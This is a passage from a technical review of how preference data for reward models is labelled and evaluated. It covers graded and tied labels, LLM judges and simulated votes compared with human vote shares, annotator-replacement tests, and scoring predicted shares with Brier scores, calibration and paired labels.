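where Z is the number for one annotator's answer. Ordinary binary labels satisfy this by definition, and finer grades can satisfy it with much less noise. If 80% of people prefer a response, a binary label has a variance of 0.16. Suppose annotators may also declare a tie, and that 60% answer "better" and 40% "same". The average is still 0.80, but the variance falls to 0.06, so one such answer is worth 2.7 binary ones. With five grades, an answer could be worth as much as 16.

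Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer feedback never increases the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem, which measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee of performance on new data. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were also more accurate, and including some ties helped. One experimental condition used the true preference probability as the label, which no annotator could supply, so the experiments do not show that people's own grades satisfy the assumption.

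There is good reason to doubt that an answer's average grade matches the share of people who prefer it. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a typo. Everyone slightly prefers the clean one, so its share is 100%, but its average grade is 0.75. Treating that grade as a share would mistake a weak preference for a divided population. Grades may also depend on how the annotators were trained. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor mostly chose "better" for one response or the other, while those from another vendor gave answers close to even. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect the vendors' training caused the difference, though the second group may also have had easier prompts.

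A similar problem affects losses that weight each judgment by its strength. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiply the usual loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%, while a margin brought no improvement. But if 60% of people slightly prefer the short necklace answer and 40% much prefer the long one, a model trained on their individual judgments with this loss will predict a share of 33% for the short answer, even though 60% would choose it. The 33% may still be a reasonable measure of overall satisfaction.

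Ties need similar care. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each scenario. About 7% of the answers were neutral, and the researchers counted each as half a vote for each side, so ten neutral answers and a five-to-five split both give 50%. Recording the number of ties next to the share distinguishes the two cases. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder for differences. Among pairs whose responses had received equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had a clear winner in the direct comparison.

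### Asking people what others would choose

Liu, Pan and colleagues propose changing the instructions so that their assumption holds. The new instructions would define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This resolves the typo example, since an annotator who expects everyone to prefer the answer without the typo would now choose the top grade. But it also means asking annotators what they think others want instead of what they want themselves, as Padmakumar and colleagues did for their test set.

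The argument for asking annotators to guess other people's preferences is the wisdom of crowds. At a contest in England, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Errors in guesses about other people's tastes may not average out in the same way. If most annotators prefer detailed responses and assume that others do too, adding more annotators will not remove the error.

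Suppose annotators guess what percentage of people prefer a response, and their guesses scatter by 20 points around a value that is itself 10 points off. With four people per pair, the average guess has a typical error of 14 points, compared with 25 for four direct votes on an evenly split pair. Guesses therefore suit small panels, but beyond 21 people direct votes are more accurate, because their error keeps shrinking while the shared bias in the guesses remains. A developer can also ask each annotator both for their own preference and for a guess. Comparing the two, averaged over many pairs, shows whether the guesses tend to be too high or too low, but isn't enough to correct the guess for each pair.

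### Choosing pairs actively

Active learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by selecting the examples a model would learn most from. It works well when there is a correct answer. In one test, *ActiveLab* (2023) started with 500 labelled examples from a robot navigation task and added 100 at a time from a pool of 1,500. Selecting the most informative examples clearly beat random selection, even with a noisy annotator.

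Disagreement between people makes it harder to choose which pairs to label. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) develops an active method for choosing which movements of simulated robots to compare. The method generally matched or beat its competitors when a single artificial annotator supplied the labels, but none of the active methods beat random selection with crowdsourced human labels, probably because those labels mixed several people's preferences. A common strategy is to collect labels for the pairs on which the model is least certain, but people may simply be split on those pairs, in which case another label will not make the model more certain.

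Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, combine active selection with cheap votes from a language model. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the judge's choices do too, except for a systematic deviation:

log odds that the judge prefers A = human reward gap + judge's deviation

A smaller set of human labels helps separate the two terms. Calibrating the judge in advance is not enough, because active selection changes which pairs it rates. Suppose the judge overrates long answers to requests for advice and underrates them on factual questions. These errors may cancel over the whole dataset, but not if the algorithm mostly selects requests for advice.

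Their method therefore looks for pairs on which the judge's bias is easy to tell apart from human preference. In the simplest case, with one feature that people care about and one that misleads the judge, the information about human preferences is

human labels' information + (1 − ρ²) × judge labels' information

where ρ measures how closely the two features move together across the selected pairs. If people like detail, the judge overrates length, and ρ is 0.9, the judge's labels keep only 19% of their value. Selecting pairs in which the longer answer isn't the more detailed one lowers ρ. The algorithm also favours pairs that matter for the language model's eventual behaviour, since some errors in the reward would hardly change what it writes.

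Du, Zhang and colleagues tested a method that accounts for a judge's bias when selecting pairs, using Chatbot Arena data and 17 different judges. Compared with a similar method that ignored this bias, it reduced the average loss from using estimated instead of true rewards by 29.1%, although the "true" rewards were also estimated from data. It also predicted held-out human choices better. However, it can perform worse than the method that ignores bias if its description of the judge's bias, learned from earlier human and judge labels, is inaccurate.

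Their model gives the whole population a single reward function, so it can't detect disagreement that its features don't explain. A developer who wants to estimate the share of people who prefer each response could still use active selection for most of the training data. The repeated labels should come from a separate random subset, because pairs chosen for being informative are not typical of the rest.

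## Whether simulated votes divide as people do

A language model's simulated votes can be used to estimate what share of people prefer each response only if they split on roughly the same pairs as people's votes, and in roughly the same proportions. Researchers have mostly run the easier test of whether the model picks the response that most people prefer.

### Three ways to compare simulated and human votes

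A developer with repeated human labels on a few pairs can compare them with simulated votes in three ways. Agreement with the majority measures how often most simulated votes go to the response most people prefer. Agreement with the share measures how close the fraction of simulated votes for a response is to the fraction of people who prefer it. Detection measures whether simulated votes are more evenly split on the pairs where people are more evenly split.

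In the table, two imaginary judges each vote ten times on four pairs. The figures are the percentages of votes for the first response.

| Response pair | People | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct sum, wrong sum | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Clear summary, garbled summary | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Short necklace answer, long one | 55% | 100% | 80% |
| Answering a borderline request, refusing it | 60% | 100% | 90% |

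Both judges pick the majority's favourite on all four pairs. But Judge A's shares are off by 28 points on average, and its votes divide only on the two pairs where people nearly all agree, so a developer who used them to find contested pairs would pick the wrong ones. Judge B's shares are off by 15 points on average, but its votes divide on the pairs where people are divided.

Judge B's overconfidence is easier to fix. Temperature scaling fitted to some human labels would bring its shares closer to the human ones. Rescaling can't help Judge A, because any adjustment that lowers its 100% towards 55% would leave its 90% and 80% at least as low.

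### What a judge does when people diverge

Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chatbots, and counted how often it named a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Human annotators' preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
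| Significantly prefer opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed, but not on the pairs with the strongest disagreement. The judge named fewer winners when people saw a tie. Its votes seem to reflect whether people care about the difference between two responses, but not whether they agree on which is better.

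These figures are weaker evidence against simulation than they look, because a single verdict doesn't record what share of people would prefer each answer. A judge that correctly estimated that 55% of people would choose the short necklace answer could still name it the winner rather than declare a tie. The experiment shows that a developer can't find contested pairs by looking for ties, but it leaves open how ten votes from the same model would divide.

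The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of response, which is more worrying for simulation because extra votes from the same model would not remove that bias. On diverging pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both responses were refusals and only one encouraged the user to seek professional help, that one won 77% of the time and lost 12%.

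### Models agree with each other more than people do

Votes from several different models may vary less than votes from several people. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, measured agreement between models while building a Chinese preference dataset with language models as annotators. Three PhD students chose the better response in each of 300 pairs, with ties allowed, and any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. Six language models from six developers judged the same data, and any two of them agreed on 90% to 96%. On average, two models disagreed about a third as often as two people.

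The models also agreed with the students 83% of the time on average, more often than the students agreed with each other (78%). This is a success on a test of majority agreement, but a developer who treated the six models as a panel would greatly underestimate how much people disagree.

Both results would be expected if models tend to pick the majority's favourite. If people split 88/12 on every pair, two random people agree 79% of the time. A model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 88% of the time and with another such model every time. So as models get better at predicting the majority, their disagreements become less useful for estimating how people divide.

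The size of the gap in *TaP* is uncertain. The human judges were three PhD students in computer science, a small and unusual sample. They could call a tie whenever they liked, whereas the models' preferences came from scores on four qualities, averaged over both orders of the responses. Some of the human disagreement may therefore be about when to call a tie.

### Why sampling one model is not sampling people

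When developers sample one model repeatedly, the split in its votes depends partly on settings unrelated to people's preferences, such as temperature, which divides the model's log odds before sampling. If a model has a 90% chance of voting for the short necklace answer at a temperature of 1, the chance is 99% at 0.5 and 75% at 2. Developers can therefore produce almost any degree of disagreement by changing the temperature, even if the population stays the same.

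The order of the responses also affects the votes. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues had 13 models choose between two solutions to programming problems, then choose again with the order reversed. GPT-5-mini picked the same solution both times in 63% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Qwen3-8B almost never did, because it kept choosing the same position. If a developer shuffled the order and counted Qwen3-8B's votes, every pair would appear to split 50/50.

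There is still a reasonable argument for simulation. Language models are trained on text by a huge number of people, so they may well have learned how opinions on a question are distributed. The difficulty is getting their votes to reflect that distribution. Padmakumar and colleagues asked for the better answer in their prompt. Given that prompt, a model could have learned correctly that 60% of people prefer the short answer and still vote for it ten times out of ten.

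*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* compares two ways of predicting how annotators divide. One asks a model what proportion of annotators would give a certain label, and the other asks it ten times for the most likely human label and counts the answers. The 120 comparisons covered different models, prompts and five datasets, including HelpSteer2. On random samples of items, the stated proportions were closer to the human shares in 92.5% of comparisons and tracked disagreement better in 95%. But repeated sampling identified the majority label better in about 70%.

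The question itself partly explains this result. A model that answered it perfectly would give the most likely human label every time, so its ten votes would always be unanimous. Sampling might work better if each prompt asked for the view of one randomly chosen person. For now, though, the evidence for asking for a percentage is much stronger than the evidence for counting votes.

### How well models predict human vote shares

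The same study gives the most direct test on preference data. The researchers took 1,000 random HelpSteer2 pairs and 200 contested pairs, on which at least two annotators disagreed with the majority. They asked models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters to give percentages. They also fine-tuned two much smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3, on human vote shares.

For the prompted models, the table shows averages over model sizes. The correlation is between the variance implied by the predicted share, p(1 − p), and the variance of the human votes. The errors are average distances from the human share, in percentage points.

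| Method | Correlation, random pairs | Error, random pairs | Error, contested pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat models, answering directly | 0.14 | 25 | 27 |
| Chat models, reasoning first | 0.18 | 25 | 20 |
| Models trained to reason on checkable problems | 0.14 | 25 | 24 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.00 | 27 | 9 |
| DeBERTa-V3, fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.02 | 27 | 11 |

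The prompted models predicted which pairs people disagree on only weakly, with a best correlation of 0.23. However, small panels make the predictions look worse than they are. If a pair splits 70/30 in the population, even a perfect prediction will differ from a five-person panel by 17 percentage points on average. The noise in the panels also lowers the correlations.

The choice of pairs may also have mattered. The researchers kept only items with more than three annotations, which in HelpSteer2 are largely those on which the first three annotators disagreed widely. The random sample therefore probably contained more disagreement than the full dataset, and ranking pairs by how contested they are is harder when most of them are contested.

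The fine-tuned models' low errors on contested pairs are misleading. If five annotators split three to two, a prediction of 50% is off by only 10 points. ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3 had errors of 9 and 11 points, which they could have achieved by predicting about 50% for every pair. Their near-zero correlations on the random pairs suggest that they did. On HelpSteer2, there is little sign that these two models learned which pairs divide people, although the researchers count the results on contested pairs as a success for fine-tuning.

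Fine-tuning on human votes worked better on a hate speech dataset, where DeBERTa-V3's correlation with human disagreement was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model. On HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues' larger classifier detected strongly diverging pairs better than chance. The signal in preference data may be too weak or subtle for models as small as ModernBERT.

Adding five example items with human votes to the prompt made the predicted HelpSteer2 shares worse in every comparison. Larger models generally did better on the random HelpSteer2 pairs, but not on the contested ones.

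Training on problems with checkable answers also seems to make models worse at simulating votes when people disagree. Across all five datasets, models with this training beat ordinary chat models in 18% of comparisons on contested items. The researchers read 40 cases from the hate speech and emotion datasets in which the two kinds of model gave different answers. In 85% of them, the model trained on checkable problems treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model allowed for people with different backgrounds.

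These models date from around the start of 2025. Newer ones may predict shares better, but the tests of current models discussed below measure whether a model's verdict agrees with people's, not whether its predicted share is right.

### Getting the overall distribution right

A model can also match human ratings across a whole dataset without matching them on individual pairs. Mokhova and colleagues collected ratings for 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in amount of commenting, division into functions, readability, or use of time and memory. Three experienced programmers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. Five language models then rated the same pairs.

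The table compares all of a model's ratings with all of the human ratings using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It also shows how far the model's rating is from the mean expert rating on a typical pair.

| Model | Divergence from the pooled human ratings | Distance from the expert mean, per pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.28 | 1.49 |
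| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.39 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.57 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 0.72 | 1.89 |

GPT-5-mini used the rating scale much as the experts did, while most of the other models favored extreme ratings. But it was one of the worst at predicting how the experts would rate a given pair. Shuffling the experts' ratings among the pairs would perfectly match their overall use of the scale.

Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. Comparing that figure with GPT-5-mini's 1.85 understates the model's gap from the experts, because the model was compared with the mean of three ratings, which varies less than a single rating. If the experts' ratings are roughly normally distributed, a fourth expert would be about 1.4 points from the mean of the other three. By that estimate, GPT-5-mini was clearly worse than another expert, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly worse,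 and Qwen3-Coder-30B was slightly better.

A rating close to the experts' mean isn't evidence that the model can predict how much they disagree. A model that rated every pair near the middle of the scale would do well on this measure whether the experts all gave middling ratings or split evenly between 0 and 5.

### What personas change

Personas, such as a retired teacher or a hurried engineer, put differences between people into the prompt, so the simulated votes can divide for the same reasons that people's votes do. But even with the right mix of personas, the simulated share of votes for each response is reliable only if the people they describe would vote as the model predicts.

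Suppose 70% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer short answers, but a model always votes "short" when simulating a younger person and "long" when simulating an older one. This removes the disagreement within each group and exaggerates the disagreement between them. If the population is half young and half old, the true share preferring short answers is 55% and the simulated share is 50%, so the simulation looks accurate. If the population is 80% young, the true share is 64% but the simulated share is 80%.

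*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test chatbots, provides some evidence that simulated votes vary too little within personas. It compares human judges with language models judging from a given user's point of view. On ordinary prompts, agreement was about 90% or higher among both people and models. On prompts personalised for the user, two people agreed only 40% of the time, while the models always agreed. That perfect agreement means little, though, because the researchers had selected these items for high consensus. When judges compared responses on separate qualities such as tone, models agreed on 91.7% of judgments and people on 58.0%, excluding ties.

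The human figures come from few items and vary widely, with a reported spread of 34 points around the 58%. The direction of the result is plausible, because a short description leaves out most of what makes two real people differ, and different models may fill in the rest with the same stereotype. It also fits the mixed or poor results for personas that *From Fallback to Frontline* cites. But this evidence doesn't show that a large, carefully weighted set of personas would fail to reproduce human shares on preference pairs. Testing that would require comparing such a set with repeated human votes on each pair.

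### Tests for replacing an annotator

A separate line of research examines when using a language model as an annotator alongside humans is statistically justified. Calderon, Reichart and Dror's ALT-TEST (2025) leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the rest at least as well as the omitted person did, within a margin that allows for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators.

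Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, used this method to check GPT-5-mini as a judge of persuasive writing. Each of 288 people read ten pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose the more persuasive argument in each pair. There were 50 pairs, so each received about 58 votes. GPT-5-mini had an 84.1% probability of matching the rest of the group at least as well as the person left out did.

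GPT-5-mini did well on the ALT-TEST because a typical person is not very good at predicting the majority's favourite either. People agreed with each other only 56% of the time. If every pair had the same split, it would be about 67/33, and a random person would pick the majority's favourite 67% of the time. GPT-5-mini picked it on 72% of the pairs, with a standard error of about 6 points.

Bamberger and colleagues also found that the model's choices correlated significantly with the share of people preferring each argument. The choices therefore contain some information about which argument more people find persuasive. But the model only picked one argument from each pair and did not estimate the share.

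The ALT-TEST needs the same annotators to label every item, and so does the Statistical Turing Test, which asks whether replacing an annotator with a model leaves agreement unchanged. Preference datasets rarely meet this condition. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove it by comparing panels assembled separately for each item:

1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, and three human labels for each item.
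2. Make a copy of these panels in which the model's label replaces one of the three human labels, chosen at random.
3. Calculate the agreement in both sets of panels, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.
4. Repeat this many times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

R_mixed − R_human + 0.1 × (1 − R_human) > 0

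Here R_human is the agreement among people, and R_mixed is the agreement after the model replaces one of them. The last term on the left allows the model to increase disagreement by up to 10%. About 100 items are often enough to reach a conclusion.

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 if each could use its best prompt. The researchers could check the verdicts on one dataset, which contained photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

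On MultiPref, agreement among people was 0.28. It rose to 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.30 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but fell to 0.24 with two versions of GPT-5.6 and to 0.12 with Llama-3.1-8B. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro implies that the model's agreement with a random annotator was roughly 0.36, higher than another person's would have been.

The test is less informative when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that labelled items at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. MultiPref meets that threshold, but Bamberger and colleagues' arguments, with agreement of 0.12, would not.

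### What passing would license

Omar and colleagues designed the main test for people who want one label per item and regard agreement as a sign of quality. A developer who wants to estimate the share of people who prefer each response should be wary of a model that raises agreement. Suppose people split 80/20 on every pair, and the majority prefers the first response in half of the pairs. Agreement among people is then 0.36. A model that always picks the majority's favourite raises it to 0.52 and passes the test easily, although it never votes with the other 20%.

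For studies of disagreement, they propose an equivalence version of the test, which a model fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. In this example the margin is 0.064, so the model that always follows the majority would fail.

Even the equivalence version can't show that repeated votes from one model reproduce the human share, because it uses only one label from the model per item. For example, one model might vote for the majority's favourite with 80% probability on every pair, just as a random person would. Another might never change its vote on a given pair, but pick the majority's favourite on 80% of the pairs and the minority's on the rest. Both would agree with a random person 68% of the time, as often as another person does, so both would pass with enough data. As with single human labels, one vote per pair can't distinguish the two models. If a developer sampled ten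 votes per pair, the first model's votes would typically split eight to two, while the second's would be unanimous.

A model can also pass on the whole population without representing each group in it. Omar and colleagues used DICES-350, a dataset of safety judgments about conversations, with annotators divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the full set of annotators with their best prompts, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group when each was tested separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both GPT-5.6 models failed for Latinx annotators.

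Passing the main test would therefore justify replacing one of three human labels with a model's label on similar items, if the aim is to find the answer that people tend to share. Adding ten of the model's votes to a single human label, and treating the result as the share of people who prefer each response, would require a different test. That test would compare the distribution of the model's votes on each item with the distribution of people's votes, which Omar and colleagues leave to future work.

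## Testing predicted shares when each test pair has one judgment

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of people will prefer the longer response in a pair, but the only annotator who judged the pair chose the shorter one. The model may be wrong, or the annotator may belong to the other 30%. We cannot tell which from a single label, and the same is true for every other pair in the test set.

Averages over many single labels can show which of two models is closer to the true shares, and whether a model is too confident overall. But measuring how far a model's predictions typically are from the true shares requires a second label on at least some of the test pairs.

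### What the Brier score can compare

Let q be the predicted share for a pair, p* the true share and y the label, 1 or 0. The Brier score, the average of (q − y)², has the same two parts on test pairs as in training, because the cross term in the square of (q − p*) + (p* − y) averages to zero:

expected Brier score = E[(q − p*)²] + E[p*(1 − p*)]

The first part is the model's mean squared error against the true shares. The second part depends only on how much people disagree, so it is the same for every model tested on the same pairs. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the second part and leaves the difference between their mean squared errors.

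For example, suppose 80% of people prefer the longer response on half of the test pairs and 60% prefer it on the other half. Model A predicts 70% for every pair, while model B predicts each share correctly. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.20. The gap is only 0.01 because it equals the square of A's 10-point error on each pair.

Both models should be scored on the same pairs. With 1,000 shared pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.003, small enough to detect the gap of 0.01. With a separate set of 1,000 pairs for each model, the standard error would be about 0.008, and people might also disagree more on one set than on the other.

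Always predicting 50% is a useful baseline because it scores 0.25 on any test set. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the Bradley-Terry model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 0.267 on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. If the benchmark's labels are individual votes, the model's predictions were further from the true shares than a constant 50% would have been, even though the model picked the preferred response 60.9% of the time.

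Like the Brier score, log loss splits into two terms. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the predicted shares from the true shares, and the other depends only on how much people disagree. The two scores can rank models differently because log loss penalises overconfidence near 0% and 100% more heavily.

The value of either score is much harder to interpret than a difference in scores. The table shows how a constant prediction of 70% performs in the two worlds described earlier, one where people split 70/30 on every pair and one where they agree on every pair.

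| Measure | World 1 (split on every pair) | World 2 (unanimous on every pair) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Mean squared error against the true share | 0 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of a model that knew every share | 70% | 100% |

A developer with single labels can compute only the first four rows, which are identical.

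Single labels do give upper and lower bounds on a model's squared error. The squared error cannot exceed the model's Brier score, because the disagreement term is never negative. It also cannot be less than the difference between the model's Brier score and a better model's score on the same pairs. If a model scores 0.21 and the best rival scores 0.19, the model's squared error is between 0.02 and 0.21, so its typical error is between 14 and 46 percentage points.

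### Calibration against votes and against majorities

A calibration check groups test pairs by their predicted share and compares each group's average prediction with the fraction of its labels that favour the first response. One label per pair is enough for this. However, a group whose prediction is right on average can contain pairs with very different true shares. Johnson and colleagues call the resulting error "grouping loss" and note that it can be bounded from below but is difficult to bound from above.

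Splitting a group of pairs that have the same predicted share can give a lower bound on the model's typical error in that group. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of people would prefer the longer response. Judges might prefer it in 80% of the pairs where the user wants an explanation and 60% of the pairs where the user wants a quick fact. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the model's typical error in that group is at least 10 percentage points.

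Many researchers instead measure calibration against the majority label, which makes accurate shares look underconfident, as in Kohli's experiment. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using sentence pairs for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. They compared RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, with an "oracle" that output the exact human vote shares.

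| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the majority | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Calibration error against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the human vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The perfect predictor had the worst calibration by the usual measure. It always matched the majority, but its average confidence was only 75%, the average size of the majority. The 25-point gap between its accuracy and its confidence was counted as underconfidence.

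Temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the human shares. It left fewer very large errors, but also fewer sentence pairs on which the predictions almost exactly matched the human shares. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test set itself, so a developer who tunes it on other data should expect no better calibration.

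This criticism applies to majority labels. If each label is instead one randomly drawn vote, the oracle is calibrated, because 75% of votes go to the majority's choice on pairs with a 75% majority. A dataset with one vote per pair is therefore better for testing predicted shares than one that reports only the winner of each panel. Li and colleagues use majority labels for both their Brier scores and their calibration errors, so neither measures how well the models predict shares.

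### When 70% accuracy is as good as it gets

Accuracy on single labels has a ceiling that depends on the population. On a pair with share p*, a model that picks the first response is right with probability p*, and one that picks the second is right with probability 1 − p*. The best attainable accuracy is therefore

E[max(p*, 1 − p*)]

which is 70% in world 1 and 100% in world 2. A reward model that is 70% accurate may have learned everything the shares can teach it about picking winners, or it may be failing on three pairs in ten.

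The rate at which two people agree narrows this down. If a is the probability that two independently drawn annotators agree, then

a ≤ best attainable accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals a if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and reaches the upper limit if every pair has the same split.

Anthropic reported about 63% agreement on its comparisons. If that figure holds for two random annotators, the ceiling on accuracy is between 63% and 75%. The ordinary reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness, so it may have been close to the ceiling or several points below it.

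The highest possible accuracy also depends on how many votes determine each test label. When people split 70/30 on every pair, it is 70% against a single vote, 78% against a majority of three and 84% against a majority of five. Accuracy figures from datasets with different numbers of votes per label are therefore not comparable, even if the response pairs are the same.

### What a second label adds

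If a second annotator judges each test pair, a developer can use Lee and Barber's error estimate, which for a prediction q is

(q − y₁)(q − y₂)

For any one pair this product is useless and may be negative, but its average over many pairs is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error.

The table shows the expected number of pairs with each outcome, out of 1,000 pairs with a predicted share of 70%. It covers both worlds and a third population in which the shares vary from pair to pair.

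| Two labels | Product | World 1 | World 2 | Third population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both favour the longer response | 0.09 | 490 | 700 | 540 |
| They disagree | −0.21 | 420 | 0 | 320 |
| Both favour the shorter response | 0.49 | 90 | 300 | 140 |
| Average product | | 0 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In all three populations, 70% of labels favour the longer response and the Brier score is 0.21. The average product differs across the populations and matches the true squared error in each. In the third population, the typical error is √0.05, or about 22 percentage points, and its 95% interval with 1,000 pairs runs from about 19 to 25 points.

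The same estimate can be written as

squared error = Brier score − ½ × (rate at which the two labels disagree)

For the third population this is 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05. Half the disagreement rate estimates E[p*(1 − p*)], the part of the Brier score that single labels can't determine.

This method requires the two labels to be independent draws from the same population. The expected product is the squared error plus the covariance between the two labels on the same pair. If one person with firm preferences supplies both labels, the labels always match, and a model that is exactly right in world 1 appears to have a squared error of 0.21. The same kind of bias arises if an annotator can see the earlier label, or if the labels come from a panel filtered for agreement, like those in the original public release of HelpSteer2.

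Labels from two different populations cause a different error. If 70% of crowdworkers and 50% of experts prefer a response, and each group supplies one label, a prediction of 60% gives an average product of −0.01. On MultiPref, a developer can avoid this by taking both labels from the same group, or by defining the population as a mixture of the groups and drawing both labels from that mixture.

The test pairs must also stay out of training. A model that has memorised y₁ predicts exactly that label, so the product is zero and the model appears perfect.

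To check a model's estimates of its own error, Johnson and colleagues divide each product by the estimated squared error for that pair and average the results. An average near 1 means the estimated errors are about right overall, while an average of 4 means typical errors are about twice as large as estimated. They set a small minimum for the estimated error because dividing by a number close to zero would let a few pairs dominate the average.

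### Scoring against several votes

With m votes per test pair, the natural measure is the squared distance between the prediction and the observed share p̂. Its expected value is

(q − p*)² + p*(1 − p*) / m

so a test set with several votes per pair has the same problem as one with single labels, divided by m. From two votes upwards, subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1) from each squared distance removes the excess on average. With exactly two votes, the result is identical to the product above.

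Absolute distance, unlike squared distance, favours overconfident models when panels are small. If 90% of people prefer the first response in each pair and each pair gets three votes, a model that correctly predicts 90% will be 14.6 points from the observed share on average. A model that predicts 100% will be only 10 points away, because most of these panels are unanimous. Baan and colleagues recommend a measure that reduces to absolute distance when there are two options, and describe it as a proper scoring rule. It is a reasonable choice with their 100 votes per item, but it has this bias with only a handful.

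They also compare the entropy of the prediction with that of the human votes, which shows whether a model's predictions are too certain or too uncertain. This comparison ignores which response people prefer, so a prediction of 30% has the same entropy as a true share of 70%. That makes it a poor replacement for squared error, though it is still useful as a supplement.

Baan and colleagues built two stand-ins for an ideal model to find out what a good result would look like. Each stand-in predicted the shares from 20 randomly chosen votes per item. Their error distributions were nearly identical, with a total variation distance of 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between RoBERTa's error distribution and a stand-in's was 0.500, or 0.454 after temperature scaling. A developer with a few large panels can build similar stand-ins and compare a model with them, which is more informative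 than comparing it only with other models.

The choice of distance matters more for ratings on a scale, because the Wasserstein distance, unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, accounts for how far apart two scores are. When Wang and colleagues tested their diffusion reward model on HelpSteer2's correctness ratings, the order of two simple baselines depended on which distance they used. A single predicted score was slightly better than the overall distribution of scores by the Wasserstein distance (0.995 against 1.019) but much worse by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.415 against 0.224).

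Small panels also lower AUROC, which measures how well a model detects diverging pairs. Consider a test set in which half of the pairs split 50/50 and half split 90/10, and count a pair as diverging if any of its four annotators dissents. Some evenly split pairs will look unanimous, and many lopsided pairs will show a dissenter. As a result, a model that predicted every true share exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.78. Current models reach around 0.6, which is still low but closer to the best attainable score than it seems.

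### How pooled agreement can flatter a model

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines another common test, which compares a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. The paper measures both with Krippendorff's alpha, using Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for a set of sentence pairs that each have five human labels.

| Test items | Share of items | Agreement among people | Model's majority label with human majority label |
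| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model is much less reliable than a person on items where people agree, but it does better than people on items where they disagree, so over all items it appears to be as reliable as a person. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. They attribute it to the human standard being easy to match when people disagree. If two people choose opposite responses, a third label picked at random will agree with one of them, so it cannot do worse than they did.

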